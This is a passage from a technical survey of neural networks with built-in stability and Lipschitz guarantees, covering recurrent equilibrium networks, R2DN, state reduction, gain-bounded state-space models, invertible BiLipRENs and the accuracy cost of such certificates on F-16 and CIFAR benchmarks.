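When $D_{11}$ is zero, this is the strict form of the earlier contraction LMI with $\alpha = 1$. Since $B_1^\top PB_1$ has no negative eigenvalues, the lower right block also forces $2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda$ to have only positive eigenvalues. This is the well-posedness condition for equilibrium networks. The inequality therefore guarantees both that every time step has exactly one solution and that old errors fade.

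In this form $P$ multiplies $A$ and $B_1$, and $\Lambda$ multiplies $C_1$ and $D_{11}$. The remedy combines the two tricks from above. With the new unknowns $F = EA$, $\hat B_1 = EB_1$, $\hat C_1 = \Lambda C_1$ and $\hat D_{11} = \Lambda D_{11}$, it suffices that

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - Q & -\hat C_1^\top & F^\top \\ -\hat C_1 & 2\Lambda - \hat D_{11} - \hat D_{11}^\top & \hat B_1^\top \\ F & \hat B_1 & Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0 ,$$

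where $Q$ is another unknown matrix and $P = E^\top Q^{-1}E$. The 2020 network used a version of this LMI with a barrier in the loss. For the REN, the whole matrix is set equal to $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ for a free $X$, and its blocks supply the weights. Splitting the middle block into its diagonal and the part below it gives $\Lambda$ and a $\hat D_{11}$ without loops.

For one state and one neuron, the matrix

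$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has only positive eigenvalues. The corners give $Q = 1$ and $E = 1$, and the other entries give $\Lambda = 1$, $A = 0$, $B_1 = 1$ and $C_1 = 0.5$. With input weight 1, this is the familiar neuron $x_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5x_t + u_t)$.

Every REN built this way has some finite incremental gain. To impose a chosen limit $\gamma$ on that gain, Revay and colleagues add to the matrix terms that depend on $\gamma$ and on the input and output weights, and leave the rest of the construction unchanged.

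The main experiment uses vibration data from an F-16 fighter on the ground. A shaker under one wing excites the structure, and the network predicts the readings of three accelerometers. All the networks have about 118,000 parameters. The table covers RENs without loops in $D_{11}$. Its error values give the size of the prediction error relative to the size of the signal.

| Prescribed gain bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
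|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain found by search | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Test error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

Tightening the bound on the gain from 100 to 10 raises the error from 17% to 30%. Some of this increase is unavoidable because an aircraft structure resonates. If its true response to some vibration is more than ten times the input, no model with a gain of at most 10 can reproduce it. A REN with no bound on its gain, required only to be contracting, did slightly better than an LSTM of the same size. In one comparison, small adversarial disturbances produced gains of 980 in the ordinary recurrent network and 290 in the LSTM, but 37 and 8.6 in two RENs with prescribed bounds.

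The equilibrium layer accounts for much of the accuracy. The robust network of 2020, which is also contracting and has no prescribed gain, had an error of 24%. RENs with loops (a full $D_{11}$) had slightly larger errors at every bound than those without.

Guaranteed contraction also makes some designs almost automatic, such as an estimator that infers a machine's hidden state from its sensor readings. The designer trains a contracting network to reproduce the machine's next state whenever it starts from the correct present state. If the fit is exact, the true state sequence is a trajectory of the network, and contraction makes every other trajectory converge to it, so the estimate converges to the true state from any starting guess. If the fit is imperfect, the remaining error is at most proportional to the worst one-step error divided by $1-\alpha$. Revay and colleagues built such an estimator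 for a chemical reaction spreading along a line, with one sensor in the middle.

### R2DN: a feedforward network in a linear loop

A REN is slow on a graphics processor. Even without loops, its neurons have to be computed one after another, since each may depend on all the earlier ones. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the equilibrium layer by setting $D_{11} = 0$, and make up for the lost depth by replacing the activation functions with a whole feedforward network $\phi$:

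$$w_t = \phi(v_t), \qquad v_t = C_1x_t + D_{12}u_t + b_v .$$

The state and output equations remain those of the REN. Two conditions give the guarantee. The network $\phi$ must have a Lipschitz bound of 1, so that $|\Delta w_t| \le |\Delta v_t|$. The linear part, taken on its own with $w$ as an additional input and $v$ as an additional output, must have a quadratic stored quantity $V$ with

$$V_{t+1} - V_t \;\le\; |\Delta w_t|^2 - |\Delta v_t|^2 + \gamma|\Delta u_t|^2 - \tfrac1\gamma|\Delta y_t|^2 .$$

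Once the loop is closed, the difference of the first two terms on the right is at most zero. The remaining terms give the dissipation inequality for an incremental gain of $\gamma$, and its strict version also proves contraction. If only contraction matters, the last two terms drop out, and the linear part only needs a gain below 1 from $w$ to $v$. This is a small-gain argument, so the two parts can be built separately. Any existing 1-Lipschitz design can serve as $\phi$, and for contraction the linear part comes from the recipe for stable systems with one change. Before $E$ is computed, $C_1^\top C_1$ is added to the block $H_{11}$ and $\hat B_1\hat B_1^\top$ to the block $H_{22}$, where $C_1$ and $\hat B_1$ are free matrices. Then $B_1$ is set to $E^{-1}\hat B_1$.

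The small-gain test ignores signs, but this matters less here because training adjusts both parts. Training can move a linear part of $\phi$ into the linear system, which is the step that made the test succeed in the previous section. It can also absorb a rescaling of the signals between the two parts.

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs made of Sandwich layers with loop-free RENs of similar size. Times are per time step for the first three tasks and per image for the last two. In those two, the network reads each image one pixel at a time.

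| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| State estimation | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

The R2DN fitted slightly worse on the F-16 data and on CIFAR-10, and better on state estimation. It is also easier to scale up. The number of weights in an equilibrium layer grows with the square of the number of neurons, and arranging the same neurons in $L$ layers divides the number of weights by about $L$. In addition, $\phi$ can be a convolutional network, but no one knows how to put one in a REN's equilibrium layer and keep the certificate.

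All of these experiments used models that are guaranteed to be contracting but have no prescribed bound on their gain. The Lipschitz-bounded R2DN has a construction and a proof but has not yet been tested, so we don't know how it would perform in the F-16 table at a bound of 10. It also sets the direct path $D_{22}$ from input to output to zero, which Barbara and colleagues expect to limit the fit when the bound is tight.

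Another way to save computing time is to shrink the state after training. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, uses the fact that training a REN also produces its certificate $P$. Choose any set of directions in the state space, collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and after each step project the state onto those directions with

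$$V(V^\top PV)^{-1}V^\top P .$$

This is a perpendicular projection in the distance that $P$ defines, so it never moves two states further apart in that distance. The smaller network therefore inherits the contraction rate and the gain bound for any choice of directions. The choice affects only the accuracy, which Shakib improves with an iterative search. The method also applies to R2DNs.

### Linear memories and invertible models

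In the state-space models used in recent language models, the part of the network that carries memory is linear. Two linear steps combine into one step of the same form, so a graphics processor can merge 1,024 steps in ten rounds of pairing instead of running them in order. Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) gave such models a free parameterization, meaning that any parameter values keep the gain bounded, and a 2026 paper with Zakwan and Balta extends the approach to controllers for nonlinear plants.

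The one-state system $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$ with output $cx_t$ illustrates a free parameterization. Its gain is $|c|/(1-|a|)$. Setting $a = \tanh\theta_1$ and $c = \gamma(1-|a|)\tanh\theta_2$ keeps the gain below $\gamma$ for all values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. By the small-gain argument, a bound on the ordinary gain is enough to prove that a feedback loop is stable. But once the model contains nonlinear layers, this bound does not limit the effect of small input changes, so LipSSM bounds the incremental gain instead. Barbara and colleagues note that the gain-bounded models have not yet been tested at scale, and they cite evidence that small nonlinear recurrent networks can solve memory tasks that large linear ones cannot.

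Some applications need a model that also runs backwards. An engineer who wants a machine to follow a given path has to find the input that produces it. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, call a model robustly invertible if both the model and its inverse are contracting and have a finite incremental gain. Stability of the model alone does not ensure this. Consider

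$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t, \qquad y_t = cx_t + u_t .$$

Solving the second equation for $u_t$ gives the inverse, whose state follows $x_{t+1} = (0.5 - c)x_t + y_t$. The inverse is stable at $c = 1$, but at $c = 2$ an error in its starting state grows by 50% per step, even though the original model is equally stable in both cases.

The BiLipREN is a REN that satisfies

$$\mu\,\|\Delta u\|_T \le \|\Delta y\|_T \le \nu\,\|\Delta u\|_T .$$

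The lower limit keeps different inputs distinguishable. A measurement error of size $\delta$ in the output then causes an error of at most $\delta/\mu$ in the reconstructed input, plus a term for the unknown starting state. To get both limits from one quadratic condition, Zhang and colleagues in effect impose on whole sequences what a slope constraint with limits $\mu$ and $\nu$ imposes on a single neuron:

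$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} (\Delta y_t - \mu\,\Delta u_t)^\top(\nu\,\Delta u_t - \Delta y_t) \ge 0 .$$

Multiplying out the inequality and applying Cauchy–Schwarz shows that it also holds with the two signals replaced by their norms, so the ratio of the norms lies between $\mu$ and $\nu$. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it excludes invertible maps such as $y = -u$. Zhang and colleagues recover such maps by placing orthogonal matrices between several BiLipRENs. They also allow layers that preserve distances between whole sequences, such as a pure delay, $y_t = u_{t-1}$. Undoing a delay requires the next output, so models that contain one can be inverted on recorded data but not in real time.

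### What the guarantees cost

Manchester et al., in the 2026 review *Neural networks in the loop*, describe the field as an attempt to keep both expressive power and computing speed. Certificates with multipliers provide the expressive power, and direct parameterization provides the speed. The attempt has largely worked for speed, as the training times above show. Expressive power is harder to assess because the restrictions have different causes.

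Some limits of these networks come from the proof method. Sandwich networks can represent every network that LipSDP can certify, but LipSDP fails to certify some networks that do satisfy the bound. For example, the function $f(u) = u$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but no ReLU network with one hidden layer computes it on the whole real line with a LipSDP bound below 2. A Sandwich network of that shape with bound 1 therefore cannot represent it. It can do so on a bounded range, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+10) - 10$ equals $u$ for all $u$ above −10, and adding a bypass connection removes the restriction to a bounded range. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that residual ReLU networks with a built-in bound of 1 can approximate every single-output function with that Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. For such functions, the certificate may require a larger network, but it does not rule out any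 function that respects the bound. The case of several outputs is open.

Other drawbacks come from the bound itself. A regression model with a gain limit of 10 cannot imitate a steeper system, as on the F-16. A contracting network cannot store a bit forever, whichever formula generates its weights. A tight bound does not directly prevent a classifier from giving correct answers, because dividing all scores by 100 turns a bound of 100 into a bound of 1 without changing any label. The bound does limit the margins, and the training loss determines how the network uses them. Brau and colleagues describe losses with an adjustable offset and temperature. Raising the temperature certifies more images at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

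On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester found that, with a suitable bound, every design except the almost orthogonal layers classified undisturbed images more accurately than an unconstrained convolutional network. Accuracy on these images fell when the bound was too small. Under strong attacks, the smallest bounds usually did best, and on CIFAR-10 the advantage over the unconstrained network approached 60 percentage points at a perturbation length of 0.28.

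More training data recovers part of the lost accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points, and one study of CIFAR-10 found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points. At that rate, 20 more points require 16 times as much data. Standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues do not yet know of a transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

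The formulas also assume exact arithmetic. Rounding the matrix inverse in a Cayley transform produces weights that satisfy the certificate only approximately, and training in reduced precision, as LipNeXt does to save time, makes the errors larger. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the REN formula provides some margin for these errors. It is safer to test the matrix inequality again in high precision, using the finished weights. Training has already supplied $P$ and $\Lambda$, so this test requires no search, only the eigenvalues of one matrix.
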